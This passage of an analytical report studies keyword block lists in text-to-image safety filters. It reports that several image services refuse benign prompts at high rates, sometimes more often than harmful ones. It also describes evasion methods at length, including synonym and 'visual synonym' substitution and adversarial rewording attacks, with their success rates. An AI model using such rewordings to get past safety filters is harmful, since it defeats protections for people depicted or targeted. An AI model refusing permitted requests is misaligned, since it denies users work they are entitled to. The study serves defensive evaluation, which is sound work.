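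Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, built a malware detector with this property and trained and tested it on more than a million programs. It caught 62 percent of malware with a false positive rate of 1 percent. The detection rate was about 13 percent below that of an unrestricted classifier, a loss the researchers attribute to the added security. According to Microsoft, attackers can't evade a monotone malware model by adding clean features and would have to remove malicious ones.

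The protection therefore depends on how hard it is to remove features. Incer and colleagues examined the features of an earlier detector to see which ones an attacker could easily change, and in which direction. For example, a malware author can easily strip a digital signature from a program but can't easily obtain one from a trusted company. A program can import software functions it never uses, but dropping one it needs means finding another way to do the same job. The researchers kept features like these and discarded those an attacker could change at will, such as the internet addresses a program contacts.

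By that standard, many words in an image prompt are unsafe features. A user can add or remove them freely, and loses little by removing one if a good substitute exists. A block list has the mathematical form that Incer and colleagues recommend, but it often relies on the kind of feature they rejected. The only attack that matters against such a list is substitution, meaning any change that removes the listed string and keeps the picture.

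Li and Vorobeychik showed how much substitution can help an attacker. Earlier models, including Lowd and Meek's, penalized the attacker for each difference between the new message and the ideal one, weighted by importance. Li and Vorobeychik grouped interchangeable features into classes and reduced the penalty for exchanging one member for another. In simulated attacks on Enron emails, this change significantly reduced the total penalty for evasion, and the reduction grew with the size of the classes. A spammer with a fixed penalty budget could therefore evade the filter far more often than the older models implied.

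They also tested a defence that resembles a paraphrase set. It replaces the separate words in a class with one feature that is present whenever any member of the class occurs. On the Enron mail, this often did significantly better than two existing classifiers designed for adversarial settings, but it did relatively poorly on Ling-Spam. Like a paraphrase set, the defence can help only if it includes the substitutes that attackers use. Unlike a block list, which rejects a prompt on any match, a learned classifier gives the combined feature a weight, and other features can outweigh it.

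### Six premises

The claim that a fixed list is "beaten by construction" means that it must fail because of what it is, whichever words the defender chooses. Written out in full, the argument needs six premises:

- The attacker knows the list.
- Some rewrite of the prompt contains nothing on the list.
- That rewrite still produces the wanted picture.
- It costs the attacker less than G.
- The list stays the same until the attacker has used the rewrite.
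- No other check stops the prompt or the picture.

If all six premises are true, the attacker gets the picture. The premises that an unlisted rewrite exists, that it still produces the picture, and that its cost is below G together amount to c_B(p) < G. The remaining premises connect that inequality to a real service.

**Knowledge of the list.** *SoK* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016), a survey of security in machine learning, separates attackers who have inside information about a model from those who can only probe it. The criterion assumes complete inside information. Few users of an image service will have that, but an attacker can succeed with much less. Lowd and Meek showed that anyone able to test inputs freely can learn a block-list classifier exactly, in roughly as many tests as it has features. An attacker who wants one picture needs only one acceptable expression that isn't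 on the list. Keeping the list secret doesn't change c_B(p), but it may help the defender, because an attacker who doesn't know the list may give up even when c_B(p) is below G.

The premise that **an unlisted rewrite** exists is plausible because a list is finite and people can describe the same scene in an enormous number of ways. For example, the keyword filter that Zhang and colleagues built for their tests has 1,082 terms in 14 categories, but 840 of them are in the categories for political figures, logos and cartoon characters. Eight of the other categories, including bloody content, weapons and conflicts, and drug crimes, have 20 terms each. Twenty terms are unlikely to cover every way to ask for a bloody picture.

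Vassilev (2025) argues in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* that if a policy check consists of a finite set of rules and language is infinitely ambiguous, attackers have practically limitless ways to hide what they want. Real systems limit prompt length, so the number of possible prompts is finite, but there are still far too many to test them all.

Vassilev also offers a formal proof that every set of guardrails can be evaded. It is based on Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that no finite set of mathematical rules can prove every true mathematical statement. The proof does not show that a block list can be evaded. It constructs a true statement that a checker cannot verify, which is that every program able to output a certain harmful prompt is longer than some given length. A filter does not need to verify any such statement, because it blocks a prompt whenever the prompt contains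 a listed word.

Vassilev proves that harmful prompts are unlimited in number by taking one and repeatedly attaching harmless text to it. This does not guarantee that any of them will get past a finite list. If the first prompt contains a listed word, so do all the longer ones, and a single entry blocks them all. A finite list could even block every prompt if the defender listed every character that the system accepts. Nobody would run such a service, because it would refuse every innocent request too. The premise therefore depends on the defender's need to leave ordinary language usable, as well as on the size of language.

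**A picture that survives.** OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) directly supports the third requirement. It reports that early versions of the generator were vulnerable to "visual synonyms", harmless words that lead to pictures OpenAI wants to moderate, and that these point to a weakness in classifiers that check the input. A visual synonym gives an attacker more freedom than an ordinary one, because an image prompt only has to lead to a picture that looks right, while a spammer's replacement has to mean roughly the same thing to the reader.

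Generators that start from random noise give different results for the same prompt, so a rewrite may not produce the wanted picture every time. Suppose a rewrite costs e to compose, each attempt costs t, and an attempt produces the wanted picture with probability s. The attacker needs 1/s attempts on average, so the expected cost is e + t/s. If e = 1, t = 0.5 and s = 1/4, the expected cost is 3. W should include the cost of failed attempts, because they can give a rewrite that is easy to compose a high total cost.

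**A cost below G.** Open-ended language makes an unlisted rewrite likely, but that doesn't mean any such rewrite costs less than G. If there were a million substitutes like S4, each costing 12 or more, the attacker in the example would still give up once the operator had listed K, S1, S2 and S3. Vassilev's argument doesn't mention cost, and neither spam study measured what a change of wording cost a real sender. Dalvi and colleagues assumed their costs, and Li and Vorobeychik calculated theirs from a formula.

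Evading the list probably takes little effort for many image prompts, because typing a different word takes seconds and a visual synonym may leave the picture almost unchanged. But this depends on the user, the prompt and the generator, and can be true of one request and false of another, so it has to be measured and can't be deduced from the fact that the list is finite.

An attacker who wants a single picture needs the list to stay the same only for as long as the attempt lasts, which may be a minute. A fixed list matters more for repeated use, because the attacker can reuse a substitute once they have found it, and the average effort per request falls. Real lists change. According to The Decoder, OpenAI based the lists for DALL·E 3 on its experience with DALL·E 2 and on beta testing.

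Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, give an example that separates fixed defences from changing ones. The possible attacks form an infinite list x₁, x₂, x₃, …, and on day t the defender blocks the first t of them. Some attack still works every day, but each attack xₙ stops working on day n and never works again. Every fixed list can therefore miss something even though a defender who keeps adding entries eventually stops any given attack. If only finitely many of the attacks cost less than G, the defender eventually blocks all of those, and from then on an attacker who takes cost into account gives up, although infinitely many attacks remain open.

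The premise that there is no other check is the one current services most clearly contradict. OpenAI, for example, also checks the finished picture. This puts the attacker in a difficult position, because a rewrite that preserves the forbidden picture more faithfully also gives an image checker more to detect.

An image checker also lowers the value of passing the prompt filter. If it stops a fraction b of the pictures that the filter lets through, an attempt brings in (1 − b)G on average, and the attacker continues only if c_B(p) < (1 − b)G. In the example, suppose the operator has listed K, S1 and S2, so the attacker's next option is S3, which costs 6 per attempt. With no image checker, all 100 requests pass. With one that stops 40 percent of the pictures, an attempt brings in 6 on average, which only equals its cost, so the attacker gives up even though the list still doesn't include S3.

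The argument is valid, but its conclusion is conditional. If a rewrite costs less than G and is not on the list, the filter cannot stop an attacker who knows about that rewrite. But a list being fixed does not guarantee that such a rewrite exists, or that no other check follows the filter.

### One prompt, every prompt and the whole population

A filter can "lose" in several senses. It loses on a single prompt p if c_B(p) < G. One such prompt shows that the list can't guarantee that it will keep out a determined user, and for some material, such as sexual images of children, one failure may be unacceptable. But one failure doesn't show how many other prompts would succeed.

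The filter loses on every prompt if the inequality holds for all harmful requests. This is a far stronger claim, since both the cost and the gain vary between requests. Someone who wants a bloody scene may be satisfied with any of many versions, but someone who wants a particular politician or company logo needs a picture that others will recognise, and there may be few other ways to describe it that the generator can follow. A list of names could therefore be harder to get around than a list of ordinary nouns, although the difference depends on the generator.

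If the gain varies between attackers, the result falls between the two extremes. Suppose the four substitutes stay the same, but the pictures are worth 2 to the attackers in 40 of the 100 requests, 5 in another 30, 10 in another 20 and 15 in the last 10. With K listed, all 100 requests still pass, at a cost of 1 each. Adding S1 to the list raises the cost to 3 and leaves 60 requests. Adding S2 leaves 30, and adding S3 leaves only the 10 for pictures worth 15, because S4 costs 12. Each added substitute stops some attackers, and those who remain are the ones who want the picture most. If they also want the most harmful pictures, the fall from 100 requests to 10 overstates the improvement.

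Finally, a filter can lose on balance, which means the operator would be better off without it. That depends on everyone who uses the service, and many of them are not attackers who anticipate the filter. Suppose every request again has a gain of 10, but only 40 of the 100 come from people who know the list. The other 60 come from people who type K and give up when the system refuses. Listing K alone then stops those 60, which is most of the harmful requests, even though the filter loses to every attacker who anticipates it. Adding S1 and then S2 stops no more requests, and adding S3 stops the remaining 40.

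The analysis should also account for innocent users, as Dritsoula and colleagues do in their game, where the defender doesn't know whether it faces an attacker or a harmless user. The attacker weighs the benefit of an attack against the loss from being detected, and the defender weighs correct detections against false alarms. The harmless users in that game behave at random and don't respond to the classifier, but an innocent user of an image service may reword a refused prompt and try again.

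If innocent people rarely use the word K, the filter can block those 60 requests while refusing few innocent prompts, so it can be worth running even though the other 40 get through. If K is common in innocent prompts, the refusals may do more damage than the 60 pictures would have done. We can't distinguish between these cases using the inequality c_B(p) < G, because it contains only the attacker's costs and gains.

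## How do word lists fare on reworded image prompts?

Only experiments can show how often a prompt can be reworded to avoid the listed words and still produce the intended picture. Two studies have tested word lists on reworded image prompts. Liu and colleagues did so in 2024 while developing Latent Guard, a filter meant to improve on word lists. In October 2025, Zhang and colleagues tested a list they had drawn from the same prompts it had to catch.

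### Four versions of each prompt

Liu and colleagues needed harmful prompts labelled with the concept that made each one harmful. They knew of no public dataset with such labels, so they built CoPro, which has 226,104 prompts based on their 723 concepts. The language model Mixtral 8x7B wrote captions of up to 20 words, each containing the exact concept. It then rewrote every caption to remove the harm, so that "a man gets murdered" might become "a man gets kissed".

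The other two versions replace only the concept. For the synonym version, the language model suggested a term with an equally harmful meaning. For the adversarial version, an existing attack program generated text that the image generator's text encoder encodes much like the original. The published counts work out to 56,526 prompts of each version (explicit, safe, synonym and adversarial).

Latent Guard was trained on 578 of the concepts (the "familiar" ones), and the other 145 (the "new" ones) appeared only in testing. The test on familiar concepts used 8,172 harmful prompts and 8,172 safe ones, and the test on new concepts used 9,826 of each. In each test, the word list contained that test's concepts, and the filter searched every prompt for those strings, even inside longer words. A word list isn't trained, so for the list the two tests differ only in its length and subject matter.

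The table shows accuracy, the share of prompts that each filter judged correctly. The language-model judge did not use a list.

| Test | Word list | Language-model judge | Latent Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar concepts, explicit | 0.805 | 0.747 | 0.868 |
| Familiar concepts, synonym | 0.549 | 0.764 | 0.828 |
| Familiar concepts, adversarial | 0.587 | 0.867 | 0.829 |
| New concepts, explicit | 0.895 | 0.746 | 0.867 |
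| New concepts, synonym | 0.482 | 0.757 | 0.824 |
| New concepts, adversarial | 0.494 | 0.862 | 0.819 |

### From accuracy to prompts caught

An accuracy of 0.5 sounds like half a success, but on these tests it is what a useless filter would score. Let h be the share of harmful prompts that the filter blocks and s the share of safe prompts that it lets through. Because half the prompts are harmful,

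accuracy = (h + s) / 2.

A filter that passes everything has h = 0 and s = 1, which gives 0.5. A filter that blocks everything or decides by coin toss also scores 0.5, as does any other filter that blocks the same share of harmful and safe prompts.

Liu and colleagues do not report h and s for the word list, but their accuracy figures limit both to fairly narrow ranges. The explicit and synonym tests use the same safe prompts, so s is the same in both and the drop in accuracy comes entirely from h. For the new concepts, h + s falls from 1.790 in the explicit test to 0.964 in the synonym test, so the share of harmful prompts caught falls by 0.826. Since a share must lie between 0 and 1, the list caught at least 83 percent of the explicit prompts and at most 17 percent of those with synonyms. Its accuracy on the synonym test is slightly below 0.5 because it blocked a larger share of the safe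 prompts than of the harmful ones.

The 2004 spam filter's detection rate fell in much the same way, from 80 percent of spam on unaltered mail to 15 percent after synonym replacement. But that attacker knew the filter's probabilities and chose the smallest edits that would get through. In CoPro, the language model was given only the concept, not the list, and suggested a synonym. Liu and colleagues attribute the list's remaining score of 0.549 on familiar concepts to synonyms that happened to be other listed concepts. Such matches are more likely with 578 entries than with 145. An attacker who anticipated the list would have noticed the match and picked a different word.

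The longer list also did worse on explicit prompts, scoring 0.805 to the shorter list's 0.895. Every explicit prompt was supposed to contain a listed string, so both lists should have caught nearly all of them. If they did, the longer list blocked about 39 percent of the safe prompts and the shorter one about 21 percent. Some of these errors may come from matching strings inside longer words, since a short entry can appear in an innocent word.

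Liu and colleagues tested whether harmful content survived rewording by generating pictures from CoPro prompts with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and running two image classifiers on them. The classifiers flagged 23.2 percent of the pictures from explicit prompts, 22.3 percent from synonym prompts and 22.1 percent from adversarial prompts. On average, rewording removed very little of the harm that the classifiers could detect. But the classifiers left more than three quarters of the pictures from explicit prompts unflagged, and Liu and colleagues warn that such classifiers may perform worse on generated images. The test also did not measure whether a reworded prompt produced the same scene as the original.

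The word list also did badly on prompts that nobody had reworded to evade it. Liu and colleagues tested the 578-concept list on two older collections, Unsafe Diffusion and I2P, whose harmful prompts came from Lexica, a website that collects real users' prompts. They added safe photo captions to I2P. The list scored 0.472 on Unsafe Diffusion and 0.485 on the expanded I2P. They do not report what proportion of the prompts were harmful, so 0.5 is not necessarily chance here. The results for the generated pictures are easier to interpret. With no filter, the classifiers flagged 47.1 percent of the pictures from the Unsafe Diffusion prompts. The word list reduced this to 31.5 percent and Latent Guard to 2.9 percent, although the researchers adjusted Latent Guard's threshold for each collection.

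### Matching meanings instead of strings

Latent Guard also uses a list, but it compares meanings. It takes the text encoder's numbers for the prompt, called an embedding, and has the encoder produce one for each listed concept too. A small trained layer then gives more weight to the parts of the prompt that bear on the concept. For "murder" and "a man gets murdered", it should emphasise the last word and largely ignore the rest. The layer produces one point for the concept and one for the prompt in a shared space, and the filter measures the distance D between them:

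block x if D(c, x) < γ for at least one listed concept c.

The threshold γ determines how close a prompt may come to a concept. Training the layer moved each concept closer to harmful prompts that contained it and further from other prompts, including the safe twin. The twin is important because harm is almost the only difference between it and the harmful prompt. When trained without safe prompts, Latent Guard was far worse at separating synonym prompts from safe ones.

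Latent Guard was trained only on explicit prompts, yet its accuracy stayed at about 0.82 or above on synonyms and adversarial text. An operator can add a concept without retraining it, and checking a prompt against 578 concepts takes about a millisecond. The language-model judge took 0.383 seconds per prompt. It did better than Latent Guard on adversarial text but worse on explicit prompts and synonyms.

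What Latent Guard can catch still depends on its list. When Liu and colleagues kept only a tenth of the new concepts on the list, accuracy on synonyms of those concepts fell from 0.824 to 0.615.

None of the attackers was trying to evade Latent Guard. To work on the generator, the adversarial text needed an encoding similar to that of harmful text, and Latent Guard reads the output of that same encoder. This gives it an advantage over a word list, but an attacker could search for text that works on the generator and also evades Latent Guard. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who downloads their trained filter could use it to prepare such attacks. Latent Guard's scores therefore have the same limitation as those of the adversary-aware spam filter, which was tested on disguises designed for plain naive Bayes.

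### A list taken from its own test

Zhang and colleagues got much better results from a word list. Their benchmark, T2I-RiskyPrompt, contains 6,432 harmful prompts in 14 categories, chosen from 12,251 candidates. They had GPT-4o or a similarly trained model polish the wording, generated pictures with two image models, and discarded prompts whose pictures lacked the intended harmful content.

The filter tests used Stable Diffusion 1.4, released in 2022, to generate two pictures per prompt. A prompt counted as risky if a vision-language model found the harmful content in at least one of them. In a separate check, the vision-language model had recognised 91.8 percent of risky pictures. The table gives the share of risky prompts, averaged over the 14 categories.

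| Filter | Share of prompts that yielded a risky picture |
|---|---|
| None | 0.790 |
| Word list | 0.119 |
| Text classifier | 0.170 as published; 0.247 when recalculated |
| Pornography image checker | 0.662 |
| Q16 image checker | 0.510 |
| All four together | 0.089 |

The published average for the text classifier, 0.170, appears to be a mistake. That is the result for the last category, political metaphor, while all 14 category results average 0.247. The word list comes first with either average, and by a wider margin with the corrected one.

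But Zhang and colleagues considered existing keyword lists too narrow, so they built their own by having GPT-4o extract the risky words from the benchmark's prompts. For most categories they kept the 20 most frequent words, and for politicians, logos and cartoon characters they kept every name that appeared. The list then flagged 92.9 percent of the same prompts, including all of those for logos and cartoon characters, whose names were already on it. These scores therefore don't show how well the list would work on prompts it wasn't built from.

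The polishing probably helped as well. Zhang and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to emphasise each prompt's risk category, which favours obvious words that someone trying to avoid a filter would be unlikely to use. In the categories for bloody content and drug crimes, a single keyword identified about 90 percent of the prompts.

The comparison with the image checkers is also uneven, because each checker covers only part of the benchmark, while the word list had entries for every category. The pornography checker reduced the risky share from 0.976 to 0.172 for explicit pornography, but only from 0.846 to 0.816 for weapons. Some of the list's entries are everyday words, such as "bag", "cash" and "store". The test included no innocent prompts, so it could not measure how many innocent prompts the list would have blocked.

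### The same list after rewording

Zhang and colleagues ran five published attack methods on 700 prompts, 50 from each category. The simulated attacker knew nothing in advance about the image model or the filter. Much like an ordinary user, it could submit prompts and see either a picture or a refusal. The table gives the share of prompts that yielded a risky picture with each filter in place.

| Filter | Before rewording | After the least successful attack | After the most successful attack |
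|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.64 |
| Text classifier | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.52 |
| Pornography image checker | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| Q16 image checker | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| All four together | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.25 |

The word list went from the best single filter to worse than the text classifier and Q16 when each filter faced the method that worked best against it. The method that raised the word list's figure to 0.64 had almost no effect on the text classifier, producing the 0.23. The method that worked best on the classifier still reached 0.41 against the word list. An attacker who knows which kind of filter is in use can therefore choose a method that works better against it, even without knowing what is on the list.

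The 0.02 is well below the 0.119 that the same list let through on the full benchmark, though a random sample should come close to that figure. In the weapons category, the full benchmark gave 0.222, while none of the 50 sampled prompts yielded a risky picture. Chance would almost never produce such a gap, so the sample probably consists mostly of prompts that the list already blocked. The rise from 0.02 to 0.64 shows what rewording did to those prompts, and comparing 0.64 with 0.119 would be misleading.

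The best attack's success rate against the word list ranged from 0.24 for theft and robbery to 0.90 for explicit pornography. The filter may not explain every failure, since Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced no risky picture for about a fifth of the original prompts even without a filter. An attacker who tried all five methods on each prompt would do at least as well as with the best method alone, but Zhang and colleagues do not report the combined rate.

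The results only partly support the idea that names are harder to replace than ordinary nouns. For political figures, four of the five attacks scored 0.20 or less, though the most successful scored 0.60. The attacks worked better on logos and cartoon characters, where two of them got risky pictures from at least 70 percent of those prompts.

### Named and described subjects on newer services

No published test from 2026 appears to isolate a word list on a current image service. Research has largely moved to learned filters. *InGuard* (2026) describes prompt checks as often being classifiers built on small text encoders, and *When Guidance Becomes a Guard* (2026) includes the learned filter Latent Guard among its representative defences. The closest evidence about word lists is in *Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models* (Hoag, Modas and colleagues, 2026).

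Researchers tested 14 image models in March 2026 with 1,809 prompts about 201 celebrities, fictional characters and company logos. Some prompts named the subject, while others only described its appearance. Three open models, which the researchers ran themselves, refused nothing. Refusal rates varied widely among the services. Amazon's Nova Canvas and Titan Image G2 and Runway's Gen-4 Image each refused about 80 percent of the named prompts, two to five times their rates for descriptions. Across all 14 models, the average refusal rate for descriptions was 7 to 8 percent.

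A list of names would produce that pattern. Hoag and colleagues also found that adding a description of up to 60 words to a named prompt did not reduce refusals. A list would also explain this, because it blocks any prompt that contains a listed string, whatever the other words are. But they could not see which check had refused a prompt, because the services return only a general content-moderation error. A list also can't explain every refusal, since Titan Image G2 refused 29 percent of the short descriptions and 42 percent of the longer ones, although neither contained the name.

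Unlike the tests of word lists, the study also measured how much of the picture an attacker loses by rewording. Averaged over all the models, about half of the named prompts produced a recognisable subject, compared with 27 to 28 percent of the described ones. Leaving out the name made refusal less likely, but also made the picture less likely to be the one the user wanted. These two effects roughly cancelled out on the three strictest services, where named and described prompts produced recognisable subjects at similar rates. The successful named prompts there were mostly for logos, which those services rarely refused.

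These figures probably overstate the loss for a determined attacker. A small language model wrote the descriptions, some of the celebrity descriptions were generic, and nobody revised a description after seeing a poor result. The vision-language model that judged the pictures was also only 67.7 percent accurate on a set of labelled images.

A prompt can also get through when the harm comes from how the image is used, not from a forbidden subject. *FVH-Bench* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sent 669 such prompts to 11 recent generators, including requests for forged records and for posters with unsafe medical advice. The generators refused 2.45 percent on average, and OpenAI's GPT Image 2, the strictest, refused 5.38 percent. The study did not test a word list, but many of these requests would be hard to catch with one, since a forged record can contain only words that also appear in genuine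 ones.

### Costs and real users

None of these studies reports how much time or money a successful rewrite took, or how many attempts failed first. The effort must have varied greatly. The adversarial text in CoPro required a separate computer search for each concept, whereas a user can think of a synonym unaided. Both count equally in an accuracy score, but a casual user might try only the synonym. The tests therefore support the premises that unlisted rewrites exist and that many still produce harmful pictures, but they do not show how often such a rewrite costs less than G.

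When Zhang and colleagues ran their unfiltered prompts on eight open models, the more capable models generally produced a higher share of risky pictures, with 0.790 for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 0.923 for Stable Diffusion 3. If newer models also follow indirect descriptions more faithfully, reworded prompts would produce pictures closer to what the attacker wanted than they did in these tests. But newer services also add checks that Stable Diffusion 1.4 did not have.

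Evidence from real users is sparse and concerns filters other than word lists. For *Going PLACES* (2026), participants in the Global South wrote prompts that often mixed English with other languages. For 2.13 percent of the prompts, a learned filter passed the original but flagged the researchers' full English translation. *Un-Straightening Generative AI* (2025), a study with queer artists, collected 2,092 prompts for DALL·E 3, of which the service had rejected 401. The service did not always treat the same prompt the same way, so the researchers kept repeated prompts in their data. A fixed word list would give the same result every time.

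Despite their results, Liu and colleagues recommend a word list as the first check, because it uses few resources and complements Latent Guard. NVIDIA uses one this way for its Cosmos models, which generate video. According to *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* (2025), the filter reduces each word of the prompt to its root before comparing it with a hard-coded list, so changing a word's tense or making it plural doesn't evade the filter. A synonym with a different root would still pass the list, and a language-model guard then has to catch it.

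## What does the defender pay for a longer list?

Adding entries to a block list can only reduce an attacker's choices, but it can also block more innocent prompts. The number of innocent prompts blocked never falls, because every prompt that matched the old list still matches the new one. Each new entry also blocks every innocent prompt that contains it, except those that an older entry already blocked. Meanwhile, the number of harmful requests that pass may not change. In the example with four substitutes, the first three entries stopped none of the 100 requests and the fourth stopped all of them.

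### The bill for four words

Suppose the operator in that example also receives innocent prompts, of which 100 contain K, 50 contain S1, 200 contain S2 and 2,000 contain S3. No prompt contains more than one of these words. The operator's loss is 1 for each harmful request that succeeds and 0.1 for each innocent prompt that is blocked. The numbers are invented, and the calculation is this report's own.

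The table gives the operator's total loss in three cases. In the first, all the attackers know the list and gain 10 from a picture. In the second, 60 of the 100 harmful requests come from people who type K and give up when the system refuses. In the third, all the attackers know the list, but their gain from a picture ranges from 2 to 15, divided among the requests as before.

| Words on the list | Innocent prompts blocked | Loss if all attackers adapt | Loss if 60 of 100 do not adapt | Loss if the gain varies |
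|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| K | 100 | 110 | 50 | 110 |
| K, S1 | 150 | 115 | 55 | 75 |
| K, S1, S2 | 350 | 135 | 75 | 65 |
| K, S1, S2, S3 | 2,350 | 235 | 235 | 245 |

If all the attackers adapt and gain 10, no list is worth having. The first three entries add false positives and stop no harmful requests. Listing S3 removes the loss of 100 from harmful requests but adds a loss of 200 from blocked innocent prompts. The full list would be worth having only if S3 appeared in fewer than 650 innocent prompts.

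The result changes when some people don't adapt to the filter. Listing K adds 10 to the operator's loss through false positives, so it lowers the total loss if these people make more than 10 of the 100 harmful requests. If they make 60, listing K halves the loss. Adding S1 and S2 as well would only add false positives, so the best list contains only K, even though every attacker who anticipates it gets through.

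When the gain varies, a longer list does better. Listing K alone is worse than having no filter, but adding S1 deters the 40 requests worth only 2 to the people making them, at a loss of 5 to the defender. The best list contains K, S1 and S2. Listing S3 isn't worthwhile in any of the three cases, because it is too common in innocent prompts.

Real substitutes may often resemble S3. A word for something forbidden tends to have few other uses, but many of its possible substitutes are everyday words. *Value-Aligned Prompt Moderation via Zero-Shot Agentic Rewriting for Safe Image Generation* (2025) lists "baby", "teen", "pills", "recipes", "tutorial" and "methods" in a table of blocked topics, alongside unmistakably sexual or violent terms. A filter that matched these words as strings would block harmless prompts, such as a request for a knitting tutorial.

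A defender can set a limit in advance on how much a longer list may block. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), a study of how writing about AI affects the models trained on it, used a hand-built keyword list to remove documents about misaligned AI from training data. The list was meant to catch all 230 labelled examples while removing less than 10 percent of the data. It also removed material on science, software, ecology and government. That may be tolerable for training data, where nobody is waiting for an answer and the documents' writers weren't trying to get past the list, but an image service that refused one innocent prompt in ten would annoy many customers.

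### Safety and over-refusal in five systems

Cheng and colleagues measured both kinds of error on real image generators in 2025. Their benchmark, OVERT, has 4,600 benign prompts that look risky and 1,785 harmful ones, in nine categories such as privacy, violence and self-harm. A language model wrote most of the benign prompts by converting questions from an earlier chatbot test. The researchers then gave each prompt to another model, Chameleon-7B, eight times and kept the ones it refused often enough. They made the harmful prompts by having a language model rewrite benign ones to be harmful.

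They ran the harmful prompts and a sample of 1,800 benign ones on five systems, counting DALL·E 3 twice because it behaved differently through its API and on the ChatGPT website. They tested the website by hand on 100 prompts per category. A response to a harmful prompt counted as safe if the system refused or at least two of three vision-language models classified the picture as harmless.

| System | Benign prompts refused | Safe responses to harmful prompts |
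|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 2.0% | 19.5% |
| DALL·E 3, programming interface | 18.5% | 67.4% |
| Imagen 3 | 29.1% | 57.5% |
| FLUX1.1-Pro | 35.9% | 62.2% |
| DALL·E 3, website | 51.7% | 82.5% |

Cheng and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.898 between safety and over-refusal. A rank correlation compares two orderings, and equals 1 when they agree completely and 0 when they have no tendency to agree. The five averages in the table give only 0.7, so the published figure presumably comes from the researchers' plot, which has a separate point for each system in each of four broad categories.

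The correlation is strong, but the systems differ in much more than strictness. DALL·E 3's API refused fewer benign prompts than Imagen 3 and also handled more of the harmful ones safely, so a better filter can reduce both errors at once. Comparing DALL·E 3's API with its website better isolates the effect of strictness, since Cheng and colleagues suspect that both use the same filters and that the website applies a stricter policy. If so, the stricter policy increased the share of harmful prompts handled safely by 15 percentage points and the share of benign prompts refused by 33 points.

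Refusing more prompts doesn't always make a system safer, either. For illegal activities, the DALL·E 3 website and FLUX1.1-Pro both refused the benign versions of prompts more often than the harmful ones. The DALL·E 3 website refused 74 percent of the benign prompts and 67 percent of the harmful ones, and FLUX1.1-Pro refused 72.5 percent and 58.4 percent.

OVERT doesn't isolate the effect of word lists, because the systems it tests use learned text filters, image checkers or both. Its refusal rates are also far higher than ordinary users would see, since it uses benign prompts that a model had already refused. It deliberately excludes adversarial prompts, so its safety figures apply to people who ask plainly. The same refusals would probably give less protection against people who reword their requests.

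Cheng and colleagues also had a language model reword benign prompts in two categories so that the systems would accept them. For illegal activities, this cut Imagen 3's refusals from 48 percent to 2 and the DALL·E 3 website's from 74 to 3, but human reviewers found that only 44 percent of the rewritten prompts kept their original meaning. For sexual content, 66 percent kept their meaning, and Imagen 3 still refused half of them. This suggests that innocent users have a modification cost too, and a cost of 0.1 per blocked prompt may be too low for those who can't say what they want in other words.

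*When Guidance Becomes a Guard* compares three learned prompt filters, each set to block 5 percent of innocent prompts. Averaged over collections of nudity and violence prompts, some of them written as attacks, an ordinary text classifier caught 25 percent. Latent Guard caught 40 to 43 percent, depending on the generator, and the third filter caught about as many.

Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how rare harmful prompts are. Suppose a service receives 100,000 prompts, of which 1,000 are harmful, and its filter catches 40 percent of the harmful prompts and blocks 5 percent of the rest. The filter stops 400 harmful prompts and refuses 4,950 innocent ones. Under the example's weights, a wrongful refusal does one tenth as much harm as a missed harmful prompt, so the filter causes 495 units of harm and prevents 400. The service would be better off without it. The filter prevents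 more harm than it causes only when harmful prompts make up more than about 1.2 percent of the total.

### Who gets refused

Giving every false positive the same weight ignores whose prompts are wrongly blocked. In *Not Safe for All* (2026), Kim, Choi and Kim tested whether safety filters treat a prompt differently when it is written in a dialect. They started with 4,616 prompts in standard American English, made up of 2,216 harmful prompts and 2,400 harmless photo captions. A language model translated each one into five dialects, producing 23,080 more prompts. The researchers then had a different model translate these back into standard English and found almost no change in meaning or harmfulness.

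They ran all the prompts through three filters: an open-source text classifier called NSFW-T, Latent Guard, and OpenAI's moderation service. The table gives the false positive rates of the first two. For OpenAI's service, which almost never blocked an innocent prompt in any dialect, it gives the share of harmful prompts caught.

| Variety of English | NSFW-T: innocent blocked | Latent Guard: innocent blocked | OpenAI: harmful caught |
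|---|---|---|---|
| Standard American | 15.6% | 3.8% | 30.0% |
| Chicano | 43.8% | 2.8% | 28.2% |
| African American Vernacular | 32.4% | 8.1% | 26.9% |
| Colloquial Singaporean | 21.3% | 8.6% | 28.5% |
| Indian | 15.7% | 1.3% | 29.8% |
| Jamaican | 8.0% | 6.5% | 25.4% |

NSFW-T's false positive rate rose from 15.58 percent for standard English prompts to 43.75 percent for Chicano English prompts describing the same scenes. It fell by half for Jamaican English, so unfamiliar wording alone doesn't explain the increase. Kim and colleagues tested this by adding random typing errors to the standard prompts until a text encoder placed them as far from the originals as the dialect versions were. The errors changed NSFW-T's false positive rate by less than half a percentage point on average.

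The cause appears to be training data. When the researchers trained a similar classifier on standard English alone, its false positive rates for the dialects differed from its rate for standard English by 11.5 points on average. When dialect prompts made up 1 percent of the training data, the average difference was 0.12 points. However, the test prompts all came from the same machine-translated collection, and no native speakers wrote or checked them, so real users may write quite differently.

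Nobody appears to have run this audit on a word list. A list has no training data and ignores grammar, so it wouldn't reproduce these numbers. But it could acquire a similar bias. If a defender adds slang terms to the paraphrase set because some attackers use them, most of the prompts wrongly blocked will come from people who use those terms every day.

The opposite error, letting harmful prompts through, also depends on whose language the defender knows. *CuRSE-Bench* (2026) tests image systems with prompts whose harm depends on a particular culture. One prompt filter let through 98.9 percent of them, compared with 92.1 percent of control prompts.

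### Synonym classes

A defender can treat a whole group of synonyms as the same word instead of adding paraphrases one at a time. Li and Vorobeychik tested the simplest version, a combined feature, on spam. For a block list, grouping synonyms is equivalent to listing every member of the group and has the same drawbacks.

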